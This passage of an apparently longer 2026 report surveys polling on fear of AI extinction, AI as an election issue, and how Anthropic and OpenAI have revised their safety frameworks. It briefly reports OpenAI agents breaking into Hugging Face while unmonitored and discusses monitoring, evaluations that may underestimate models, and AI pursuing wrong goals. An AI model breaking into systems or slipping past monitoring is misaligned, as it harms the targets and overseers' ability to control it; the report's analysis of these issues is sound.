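The Bentley-Gallup survey also began in 2023, after the big jump in concern, so its first result is close to a peak. A poll that started then and stopped in 2025 would have shown only the decline.

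Trust in companies followed a similar course. In 2026, 27% of Americans trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier but higher than in 2023 and 2024. Among under-30s, trust fell from 30% to 20% in one year, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. In both series, young people's attitudes have hardened on every measure since 2024.

### Fear of extinction since 2023

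Neither Pew nor Gallup asked specifically about extinction, and a person can be uneasy about AI in daily life without fearing extinction. Trends in that fear are harder to find. Our World in Data, a British site that publishes long-run statistics, says that comparable opinion data on AI over many years are rare.

Since 2023, YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth". In April 2023, YouGov (2023) found that 46% of 20,810 adults were very or somewhat concerned. The figure was 43% in a smaller YouGov (2023) poll that November. MarketingProfs reports that it had fallen to 36% around the start of December 2024. YouGov (2025) then recorded 37% in March 2025 and 43% in June. In the survey that ended on 2 April 2026, the figure was 45%.

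Both the ten-point fall from April 2023 to late 2024 and the nine-point recovery exceed the margin of error. YouGov gives a margin of 3.8 points for its 2026 survey of 1,099 people, so the margin on the difference between two surveys of that size is about 5.4 points. Claims around the end of 2024 that fear of extinction had faded were therefore correct about the public as well as about Silicon Valley.

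The recovery was almost complete three months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so that incident cannot have caused it. Answers to another YouGov question suggest that opinion turned in early 2025. The share of Americans who expected AI to have negative effects on society rose from 34% in December 2024 to 40% in March 2025 and 47% in June, and was 46% in April 2026.

In April 2023 the extinction question was the last of three, whereas in 2026 it followed more than two dozen others, many of them about possible harms such as surveillance and weapons. Respondents who had just considered those harms could have been readier to say they were concerned about another, which might have inflated the 2026 figure compared with 2023. Question order is less likely to explain the rise since late 2024, because YouGov's survey that winter also asked about jobs, the economy and society. The 2026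 sample also covered citizens, while the 2023 polls covered all adults. YouGov draws its respondents from people who signed up to take surveys.

In a follow-up poll in April 2023, YouGov found that at least four other possible causes of human extinction worried more Americans than AI did.

### Why the polls range from 27% to 73%

Single polls on the same fear give very different results, and the wording explains much of the spread. The lowest figure, 27%, comes from the survey of 3,008 registered voters discussed in Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026). The highest, 73%, comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). SmarterArticles' blog essay *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 53% of the 1,770 adults in an October 2025 Yahoo News survey by YouGov thought AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy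 humanity. The news organisation Politico commissioned another poll from the British research firm Public First, which surveyed 2,064 American adults on 13–15 September 2026.

| Pollster | Date | What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Argument | May–June 2026 | Human extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| ABC, Washington Post and Ipsos | October 2026 | There is a high risk of human extinction | 33% |
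| YouGov | March–April 2026 | They are concerned that AI will end the human race | 45% |
| Yahoo and YouGov | October 2025 | AI is at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity | 53% |
| Politico and Public First | September 2026 | There is at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac | September 2026 | They are concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

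The figures are higher for weaker claims. A person can be concerned about extinction without thinking it likely, because even a small chance of it may be disturbing. Agreeing with Quinnipiac's wording, "could potentially threaten", requires even less. Someone who puts the risk at 5% could honestly be counted in the bottom row of the table but not in the top one.

The available answers also affect the results. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) breaks the Politico result into 17% who thought that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% who saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. "Moderate" is an easy answer for people who have no firm opinion. Without the moderate answers, the total is 37%, close to the 33% who told ABC's pollsters a few weeks later that the risk was high and the 38% who told Quinnipiac that they were *very* concerned. About a third of Americans therefore seem to consider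 extinction from AI a serious prospect, and another quarter or more will agree to a milder version of the claim.

These results are hard to reconcile with The Argument's 27% and YouGov's spring survey, in which only 18% were very concerned. Opinion may have shifted over the summer, but both polls also used stronger wording than Quinnipiac's.

### Before and after September 2026

Politico's poll began five days after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and one day after Dario Amodei's public call for a slowdown, so it measured opinion at a time of intense alarm. It can't prove that the week "did move the numbers", as SmarterArticles claims, without an earlier result from the same question. The difference between Yahoo's 53% and Politico's 63% could be due entirely to the change of wording. The 63% is also close to a result from 2023, when 61% of 4,415 adults told Reuters and Ipsos that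 AI could threaten the future of civilisation, according to Reason's *Polls Reveal Americans' Fears About A.I* (2023).

Better evidence comes from a question that Quinnipiac asked both before and after the summer. In March 2026, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). At the end of September, after the Hugging Face incident, the resignations and two weeks of headlines about extinction, the figure was 53%.

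Views on the speed of development look equally stable. In February, roughly two-thirds of Americans told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots*. In a survey by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, published on 8 October, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). The comparison shows no sign of a surge in concern, although the two questions were similar rather than identical.

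The main increase in general hostility came before the autumn. Quinnipiac's measure rose between April 2025 and March 2026, and Bentley-Gallup's "more harm" share rose between its 2025 and 2026 surveys. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) also reports that the share of Americans who are angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026.

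Fear of extinction may still have jumped in September. Neither of the questions with stable answers mentions extinction, and people who already disliked AI for other reasons could have added a new fear without changing their answers. David Shor found a sudden rise in AI's importance to voters, which could reflect this new fear or people thinking more often about an opinion they already held. Repeating YouGov's extinction question with the same wording as in April would help show which explanation is right.

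Early signs suggest that the alarm did not collapse. The ABC poll's 33% in October is only slightly below the 37% who told Politico in mid-September that the risk was significant or that destruction was almost certain. The two polls asked such different questions that a four-point gap is not evidence of a fall.

### Other countries

Politico's poll covered Britain, France, Germany, Spain and Canada as well as the United States, with more than 2,000 people in each. According to Irtafax (2026), a Ukrainian-language news site, between 55% and 65% of respondents in each country saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, while between 22% and 33% thought the risk was very low or absent. Digi24, a Romanian broadcaster, reports that the share who saw at least a moderate risk was close to two-thirds in Britain, France and Canada, as in the United States.

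Americans stand out more for extreme pessimism. Among them, 17% thought that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, compared with an average of 12% across all six countries. The other five must therefore have averaged about 11%.

A single round of interviews can't show whether people have become more worried. Concern among Germans and Canadians may have dipped in 2024, as it did among Americans, or it may have risen steadily since 2023. The levels of concern may also be unusually high, because the poll took place during the same few days of alarm in every country.

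Europeans seemed calmer about AI in a nine-country survey that Social Europe discusses. They used AI, saw its benefits and wanted rules rather than bans. Men were more positive about AI than women in all nine countries. There is a similar gap in the United States, where 27% of women and 19% of men told YouGov in spring 2026 that AI scared them.

Politics divides Americans more than it divides Canadians or Europeans. In Politico's American sample, 72% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk to humanity, compared with 61% of Trump voters, although 17% of each group thought destruction almost certain. The gap was wider in the ABC poll in October, in which 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. This divide may be recent. *Study Report*, by Travis M. for the website Clearer Thinking, describes a study of 403 Americans in October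 2025 that found no relation between people's overall concern about AI and how conservative or progressive they were.

One critic, Neil Chilson, reads the international results as an ordinary panic about new technology. Chilson, who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute in the United States, told Politico that most people have heard frightening stories about AI but have not yet felt its benefits. He expects fear to subside as they gain experience. In five of the six countries, at least a third of respondents rarely or never used AI, so many people could still gain that experience.

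American trends give Chilson's prediction little support so far. The Next Web reports that the share of adults who use chatbots rose from about a third in 2024 to 49% in February 2026, and Pew's measure of concern did not fall over roughly that period. The under-30s, most of whom use chatbots, became more concerned. In the Rutgers survey, 48% of daily AI users were worried about it, almost the same as among all adults (50%). Gallup's respondents did become less negative as AI spread in the two years up to 2025, which fits his prediction, but they then became more negative again while their familiarity continued to grow.

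### Worry about jobs and worry about safety

Some of the rise in concern since 2024 is about jobs and has little to do with AI safety. In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. Gallup, which asks about the next ten years, found an increase from 73% in 2025 to 79% in 2026. The trend tables of the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) show an increase from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026.

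Fear of job losses may explain much of the rise in concern about AI among young people. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of under-30s who expected AI to lead to fewer jobs rose by 12 points in Pew's surveys, while the share who were more concerned than excited about AI rose by 16. But people aged 50 to 64 also became slightly more likely to expect job losses, from 69% to 72%, and their general concern fell by nine points over the same period. Expecting AI to destroy jobs evidently doesn't always make people more concerned about AI as a whole. People close to retirement may think the losses won't affect them, though Pew's figures can't confirm that.

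People are more likely to expect AI to reduce jobs overall than to worry about their own work. In YouGov's spring 2026 survey, 64% of adults thought that AI would reduce the total number of jobs, but 36% of employed people were concerned about losing their own job, hours or pay because of it.

Jobs also don't come first when people consider a list of possible harms. YouGov asked each respondent about ten harms drawn at random from a list of fifteen. The share who were very concerned was 63% for misleading fake video and audio, 57% for a decline of human oversight in decisions, 56% for political propaganda and 45% for the replacement of human jobs. In Clearer Thinking's study of sixteen worries, jobs came fourth, behind misinformation, scams and authoritarian control. Most of the harms that ranked above jobs are forms of misuse, so they belong to AI safety in the broad sense, though few people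 would associate them with extinction.

Misuse also worries people more than AI that acts by itself. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a survey from 16 to 18 September, found that most Americans worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, but even more worried about misuse. Misuse was the greater worry even though the summer's most prominent incident, the Hugging Face break-in, involved AI that acted by itself.

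People may not distinguish between these worries as sharply as questionnaires do. In Clearer Thinking's data, people who were more worried about any one of the sixteen harms tended to be more worried about all the others, and a single underlying factor accounted for about half of the variation in their answers. If a growing fear of unemployment makes people more hostile to AI in general, it could therefore also raise their reported worry about deepfakes or superintelligence.

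Some worries about AI seem to move people to act more than others. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports that, in message tests with 1,063 respondents, warnings about jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise people. Warnings about extinction had the least potential in every demographic group.

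## Has public concern become a political priority?

A poll measures priority better if it makes people choose between AI and other problems than if it only asks whether AI is dangerous, because the same voter can agree that AI, crime, rents and the war with Iran are all dangerous. The stricter the choice, the fewer people choose AI.

Every month Gallup asks Americans to name the country's most important problem, without suggesting any. In September 2026, 30% named the government or poor leadership, 13% the cost of living and 1% "advancement of computers/technology", the category closest to AI (Gallup, *Most Important Problem*). *Most Important Problem* and an earlier release, Gallup (2026), show that the category never rose above 1% between December 2025 and September 2026. Gallup may have counted some worries about AI elsewhere, for example under unemployment, but only 1% named unemployment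 in September.

Other questions that ask voters to name a single issue give similar results. In July, Pew Research Center (2026) asked registered voters which one issue they most wanted candidates for Congress to talk about. Of those voters, 29% gave an economic answer, while AI fell short of the 4% needed to appear in the published chart. In an October poll by the New York Times and Siena, fewer than 1% of voters called AI and data centres the most important issue for their vote, according to the Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026).

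Gallup got a much higher figure when it read out a list. Between 1 and 19 October, it asked 1,057 registered voters how important each of 11 issues was to their vote. UA.News' *Gallup names top US voter concerns ahead of midterm elections* reports that 50% called the economy extremely important, about 40% immigration and 29% climate change, which came last. AI and data centres came tenth, so their share must have been between 29% and about 40%. Around a third of voters call AI extremely important when a pollster mentions it, but hardly any bring it up themselves. An exit poll in Ohio in November got an even higher figure by asking voters how big a factor AI and data centres had been.

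| What people had to do | Poll | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Name the country's most important problem, unprompted | Gallup, September 2026 | 1% (computers and technology) |
| Give the most important issue for their vote | New York Times and Siena, October 2026 | Under 1% |
| Give their top two issues | The Argument, May–June 2026 | 6% |
| Rate each issue separately | Gallup, October 2026 | Between 29% and about 40% "extremely important" |
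| Say how big a factor it was in their vote | Ohio exit poll, November 2026 | 55% "crucial" or "major" |

Worry about AI was still widespread in the autumn of 2026, but more people were very worried about energy prices. In Pew Research Center's *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public’s Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026), based on a survey of 5,062 adults around the start of October, half were very concerned about AI's role in the economy, slightly more than the 48% who were very concerned about people being unable to find work. But 74% were very concerned about petrol and energy prices, up from 43% in January, before the war with Iran.

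### The surge of attention in September 2026

Search traffic and news coverage respond to events faster than polls do, but they measure attention rather than political priority. Someone may look up a story about runaway AI agents out of curiosity, and the number of articles depends on what editors think people will read. AI has become a higher priority only if more people choose it the next time they have to weigh it against other issues.

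Attention to AI surged in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on the 8th and Dario Amodei called for a slowdown four days later. The sudden rise David Shor found in AI's importance to voters suggests that some of this attention led voters to give AI a higher priority. Gallup's monthly question can't confirm this, because the September interviews began a week before Coxon resigned. The New York Times and Siena poll, taken after the surge, implies that the surge had persuaded at most 1% of voters to put AI first by then, even if nobody had done so in August.

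AI ranked higher in a September poll by Emerson College, where AI regulation came immediately after immigration and petrol prices, according to UA.News' *War with Iran ranks among key US midterm issues*. Rankings like this depend heavily on which issues the pollster lists. Shor's list had 39 issues and Gallup's had 11, so AI could be near the bottom of one and in the middle of the other without any difference in opinion.

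### The midterm elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026. In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) writes that anger over AI data centres, which house the computers that run AI, played a part in several key races. He adds that well-funded groups that favour faster AI development struggled to turn their spending into victories.

In a CBS News (2026) exit poll, data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important issue. Large majorities opposed having a data centre built in their community, and most of these opponents voted for Democrats. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, AI came last among the issues in several NBC exit polls, behind the cost of living and corruption.

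It is hard to tell how many votes AI changed. In Ohio, where the Democrat Sherrod Brown had made data centres a central part of his Senate campaign, opponents of local data centres voted for him. But he also had a big lead among people who rated the economy badly, according to an election-night report by CBS News (2026), and many voters may have been unhappy about both. Across the races that the Cato Institute examined, voters who called AI a crucial or major factor were more likely to back the Democrat. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) notes that Democrats rated most issues as more important than Republicans did, so this pattern could appear even if AI changed no votes.

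Voters also had little reason to switch parties over AI. The Los Angeles Times reports that in the October AP-NORC poll, few Americans thought either party had an advantage in handling the issue, although 67% disapproved of Trump's record on it.

Local ballot measures came closest to a direct vote on AI. Restrictions on data centres passed in the vast majority of places that voted on them. The Cato Institute notes that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio, and that they ranged from outright bans to zoning rules.

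A vote against a data centre is weak evidence of concern about AI safety. In PBS's *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms*, local critics complain about noise, falling property values, water use and higher electricity bills. But some of the opposition does seem to be about AI itself. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation, asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between a ban on local data centres and data centres with no AI-specific rules, and 57% chose the ban. Support for the ban fell to 38% when the alternative was data centres whose AI systems had to meet safety and security rules (*The AI Safety Majority*, 2026), even though such rules would not reduce noise or water use. The regulated option also promised job protections such as retraining, so the whole 19-point drop can't be attributed to safety.

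It is also unclear whether opposition to data centres grew as fast as campaign coverage suggested. PBS reports that it "shot" from 49% in an Annenberg poll early in the year to 61% in the summer. But *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports that seven in ten people already opposed a local AI data centre in a Gallup poll in May. The Annenberg poll let people say they were neutral, and 30% did. Among those who took a side, 70% were opposed, which matches Gallup's result. Just before the election, EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) put opposition at 72%, hardly more than in May.

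### Polls on particular policies

Most people tell pollsters they want more regulation of AI. In February and March 2026, the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,330 adult citizens whether the government had done too much, too little or about the right amount to regulate AI. The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI* reports that 65% said too little and 8% too much. Even among Republicans, 53% said too little. The 65% figure is probably the most trustworthy single figure on regulation in general, because the sponsor is academic and the question let people answer either "too much" or "too little".

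Support for a much more drastic policy looks just as high. In September the polling firm Data for Progress, which works mostly for progressive causes, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced. The bill would pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal regulator had set rules, and would permanently ban "superintelligent" AI. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that 68% supported the bill and 25% opposed it. Among Republicans, 63% supported it. The results came out the day after Coxon resigned, so the alarm that followed had little effect on them.

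AIPI's survey suggests that the 68% overstates how many people want a pause. AIPI asked voters about a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe, which resembles the Sanders-Casar pause. Voters preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but they preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66% to 21%. Two-thirds of those who would choose a ban over no regulation therefore seem to prefer strict rules to a ban. Data for Progress asked only whether people supported or opposed one bill, so those who preferred milder rules could not say so.

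One-sided descriptions also raise support. Many respondents have never thought about the policy, so the description is most of what they know about it. The Sanders-Casar bill targets AI that surpasses human cognition and resists attempts to shut it down, and few people would defend AI described that way. AIPI's most popular item, with 86% agreement, was a "guaranteed off switch" for the most powerful systems. AIPI did not explain how the switch would work or ask people to give up anything for it. It also described mandatory standards as protection against bioweapons and loss of human control, while the alternative left all responsibility for illegal activity with users. Respondents preferred the standards by 78% to 8%.

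Presenting the other side doesn't always reduce support, though. Support for a formal review of AI models before release was 65% when AIPI asked about it alone and 68% when it was presented alongside a "light touch" approach. Across eight questions about federal oversight, support ranged from 59% to 78%. AIPI has an interest in these results and recruited its respondents from people who had signed up to take online surveys, but its lowest figures are close to Annenberg's. It is safe to say that most Americans want binding rules of some kind, but the share who want a pause depends on the alternatives in the question.

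### Whether governments moved the same way

Governments can easily ignore a policy that most voters support but few vote on. In April 2026, 6% of senior congressional staff expected AI and data centres to be among voters' top three issues in the midterms, while 93% named inflation, according to Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026). The strict polls suggest the staff were about right.

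The US federal government has moved in the opposite direction to public opinion. Trump opposes slowing AI down because he fears China would gain an advantage. The White House wants companies to regulate themselves, and the accord it signed with AI developers in September is voluntary. Federal politicians have also repeatedly proposed to stop states from regulating AI, though only 16% of voters in AIPI's survey wanted the states to be stopped. Some Democrats have called for hearings or restrictions now that their party has won Congress, but Trump can veto any bill they pass.

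States have been more willing to act. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Illinois has moved in the same direction with SB 315, and California with SB 813. The Cato Institute counts more than 1,000 AI-related bills in the last two state legislative sessions, but introducing a bill takes little effort, so enacted laws are much better evidence of commitment.

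The European Union has advanced some AI rules and delayed others. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce rules for general-purpose AI models, the kind that underlie chatbots, and to fine developers who break them. But the EU adopted those rules in 2024, so the new powers mostly reflect what its politicians thought then. More recently, it postponed the duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants. Those duties deal mainly with everyday harms, whereas the rules for general-purpose models also cover catastrophic risks from the most capable systems. The delay is therefore a step back on regulation, but not clear evidence that European governments worry less about catastrophe.

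A government can also resist new rules because it thinks they would do more harm than good. The Cato Institute argues that AI safety laws in one state affect innovation far beyond its borders and can become national regulation in practice. It also notes that the World Economic Forum ranked AI-powered misinformation as the world's greatest short-term threat before the 2024 elections, but that the effect was underwhelming. It sees no sign of a direct problem in 2026 either. Other sceptics, whose case AIPI summarises, say that AI is already speeding up drug discovery and giving more people access to legal and medical expertise. They fear that premature rules would sacrifice those gains and help China.

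Supporters of regulation reply that failures which are manageable today would be intolerable once AI runs critical infrastructure or improves itself. Both sides can accept that the misinformation scare was exaggerated, because their disagreement is about the consequences of being wrong. If AI's harms appear gradually, legislators can wait to see which ones are real and write better laws, but waiting is much riskier if the first serious failure could be irreversible.

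## Have AI developers weakened their written safety commitments?

Where governments let AI companies regulate themselves, the companies' own safety frameworks are some of the most important rules. Since 2023, the leading developers have loosened the most demanding promise in those frameworks, which was to stop if they couldn't make a model safe. But they have tightened other parts, mostly by promising to publish more about risks and to watch their models more closely before release.

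### How a safety framework works

A framework is a series of if-then rules. A *capability threshold* describes something dangerous that a model might become able to do, such as helping a person with basic training make a biological weapon. The developer runs *evaluations*, tests that should show whether a model has reached the threshold. If it has, the framework requires certain safeguards, such as filters that block questions about weapons or better security against theft of the model. The framework may also set a consequence if those safeguards aren't ready, such as delaying the release or stopping training.

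The consequence for reaching a threshold unprepared is the best indication of how committed a developer is, because it can make the developer lose its lead over competitors. Without a consequence, the developer can carry on.

A safeguard that starts only above a certain level of capability can also fail without anyone breaking a rule, because it won't start if the developer underestimates the model. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

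Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks. These frameworks have served as a basis for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

### Anthropic's revisions

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of its policy's versions. It groups safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, with stricter requirements at higher levels. These are the main changes since the first version:

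| Version | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Time allowed between evaluations rises from three months to six | Loosens |
| 2.1, March 2025 | New threshold for models that could greatly help moderately resourced states to develop weapons of mass destruction | Tightens |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Threshold for AI that does AI research becomes two separate levels, with more detail on safeguards | Mostly rewords |
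| 2.2, May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to protect against sophisticated insiders | Loosens |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Pledge to stop without adequate safeguards becomes conditional on Anthropic's lead | Loosens |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Anthropic must publish safety roadmaps and risk reports | Tightens |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Clearer definition of the threshold for AI research | Rewords, according to Anthropic |
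| 3.1, April 2026 | Statement that Anthropic may pause even when the policy doesn't require it | Rewords |
| 3.2, April 2026 | A trust that helps to oversee Anthropic can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | Tightens |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Revised threshold for new chemical and biological weapons | Depends on which models the new definition excludes |

The first loosening came in October 2024, when Anthropic admitted that it had missed the deadline for its latest evaluations by three days and doubled the interval between evaluations to avoid rushed tests. A three-day delay makes little difference to safety, and rushed tests can miss dangers. More seriously, Anthropic also admitted that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, so they could have made a model look less dangerous than it was. It considered this unlikely and said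 it had begun to track such gaps.

Anthropic called version 2.2 a minor revision. It took effect in May 2025, the same month Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards, according to a summary on MarketNews. The company therefore narrowed its security requirement just as it had to start meeting that requirement. This doesn't prove that Anthropic would have failed the old requirement, but it is stronger evidence of weakening than the same edit would have been a year earlier.

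### Version 3.0 and the pledge to stop

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still stated a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable, regardless of what anyone else did.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and includes an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer hold back a dangerous model if Anthropic lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

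If Anthropic trained a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, and the model's filters didn't work, the old policy would have required Anthropic to stop until they did. The new policy would still require it to wait if its rivals were a year behind, but would let it go ahead if a rival were about to release a similar model. Frontier developers often overtake one another within months, so this exception could apply most of the time.

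In return, Anthropic agreed to new publishing requirements. AI for Less Suffering, a website that quotes the company's announcement, describes a Frontier Safety Roadmap with plans for security, alignment (making a model pursue the goals its developers intend), safeguards against misuse, and public policy. Anthropic must also publish a risk report every three to six months, with some redactions. Outside reviewers are to see a less redacted version and publicly assess its reasoning. The risk reports cover all the models Anthropic has deployed, whereas the old policy tied duties to particular thresholds.

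The roadmap's goals are not binding. One was to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for finding jailbreaks, which are tricks that make a model ignore its safeguards. The method had to find at least as much as all the outsiders Anthropic pays to look for them. Anthropic said it had "moderate confidence" of success. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that Anthropic met the goal in October, about three months early. If it had missed the deadline, it would have had to explain itself publicly, but not to stop training. Anthropic can also change a goal, as long as it records the change.

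### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' reply

According to MarketNews, Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite: capability thresholds had turned out blurrier than it expected, governments were slow to regulate, and a company could hardly meet the requirements of the highest safety levels alone. Version 3.0 therefore separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry.

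Anthropic's own log supports the point about thresholds. Two weeks before the rewrite, the company decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automated AI research, but it admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. This also fits a less flattering explanation, that the company softened its promises as its models came close to triggering them. But that threshold required a written case that Anthropic had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing the wrong goals, not a halt, and the company had just published a similar report voluntarily.

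The condition about competitors rests on another argument, that if the most careful developer stops alone, less careful ones will take the lead and the world may be no safer. GovAI partly accepts this argument. It thinks honesty about such constraints is better than "commitments that won't be followed in practice", but says the effect of the change depends on how Anthropic applies it and how other companies react.

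In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. For instance, a researcher who joined Anthropic because of the pledge can't get those years back. He also thinks the new policy is designed around flexibility, so its exact wording matters less than it used to.

GovAI and Mowshowitz could both be right, but neither establishes whether Anthropic would have kept its promise. If it would have, even for a few months, the rewrite removed a real protection. If it never would have, the promise was misleading from the start, and withdrawing it may be better than keeping up the pretence. In that case, Anthropic may have been no more willing to stop in 2023 than it is now, and the only change is that it has become more candid.

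Mowshowitz also disputes that Anthropic has to stay near the frontier of AI development to be a good influence. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he argues that a company that races to build superintelligence to set an example also pushes its rivals to race. Anthropic answers that rivals copy its good practices because they compete with it for staff and customers.

The dispute resurfaced in the autumn. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* covers an exchange between Dario Amodei, Anthropic's head, and the critic Nathan Calvin. Calvin listed version 3.0 among the company's failings and added that Anthropic had created a second, weaker framework with no binding rules about how it uses its models internally. Amodei replied that Anthropic had taken costly steps, such as delaying its model Mythos, filtering biological questions aggressively and refusing to sell to Chinese companies.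 These steps are evidence of commitment, but they don't rebut the criticism of the text, because a company can take them and still promise less than before.

### A definition that became important

Some rewordings only matter later. One threshold in version 3.0 concerned AI that doubles the rate of progress. This could mean either that AI researchers became twice as productive or that AI itself improved twice as fast. Anthropic specified the second meaning in version 3.1, and said that it had intended this all along and that the change was not significant.

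The second meaning is harder to satisfy, because doubling researchers' productivity would probably not double the speed of progress. Their experiments would still have to wait for computer chips. Anyone who had read version 3.0 in the first sense would therefore see a threshold that a model reaches later than they had expected.

By November, the difference mattered in practice, because METR's estimate that development at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed was close to the threshold. However, Anthropic defines the threshold relative to progress between 2018 and 2024, which may not be METR's baseline. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a short AI-written article that cites the Financial Times, says Anthropic had activated part of its policy. If that is correct, the policy still has some effect on what Anthropic does when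 a model becomes more dangerous.

At the end of that month, Anthropic promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of losing control depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back. But he recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, more than four times as long as the one his company adopted. The new promise is far narrower than the one Anthropic dropped in February, but it applies to the next frontier model rather than to a danger that may be years away, so outsiders will soon be able to see whether Anthropic keeps it.

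### OpenAI's second framework

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and replaced it in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had ruled out releasing any model that posed more than a "medium" risk, but would now consider releasing a "high"-risk model if it had taken appropriate precautions. The change was smaller than this suggests, because the 2023 rule applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, whereas the 2025 version rates what a model can do before safeguards. A model that could help make weapons but had excellent filters might have passed under either rule.

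OpenAI loosened its commitments more clearly on persuasion. The first version of its framework treated a model's power to persuade as a catastrophic risk. At the highest risk level, a model could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief that harms their own interests. The second version dropped this category, and OpenAI said it would address persuasion through its terms of service, for example by restricting the use of its models in political campaigns. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz accepts that society also has to respond to persuasive AI but denies that this relieves OpenAI of responsibility.

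OpenAI has since partly restored persuasion to its written commitments because of the law. In May 2026 it published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document meant to show how it meets California's and the European Union's requirements, which covers harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI (2026) says that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes internal practices that go beyond the law. However, OpenAI had removed persuasion from that voluntary framework, so the document written for regulators covers a danger that the voluntary one does not.

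*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, found that the 2025 version also took much better account of models that might pursue the wrong goals while OpenAI's own staff were using them. But the framework seldom stated how sure OpenAI had to be that a safeguard worked, so the reviewer concluded that it "isn't much of a commitment". For example, a poor filter can satisfy a policy that requires a filter but doesn't specify a success rate.

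### When a rival releases a risky model

The most controversial addition in 2025 was a clause in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* that allows the company to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed and announce the adjustment publicly. It must also judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. According to Fortune, OpenAI would also consider releasing a "critical"-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one.

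The clause makes sense if the dangerous capability is already widely available. When anyone can get instructions for a cyberattack from one company's model, a second company prevents little harm by refusing to give the same instructions, and it loses customers, perhaps to the less careful company.

The test of overall risk is the weak point, because once a rival's model is on the market, each further release adds only a little danger and almost any single release could pass. Several companies with similar clauses could then lower their standards in turn, each staying slightly more careful than the least careful one. The duty to announce an adjustment makes this harder to do quietly but doesn't prevent it.

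OpenAI's clause lets it weaken a safeguard after a competitor's release, while Anthropic's condition lets it continue without an adequate safeguard if a competitor is close behind. Both give the least careful leading developer more influence over what the others must do.

### What OpenAI changed after July 2026

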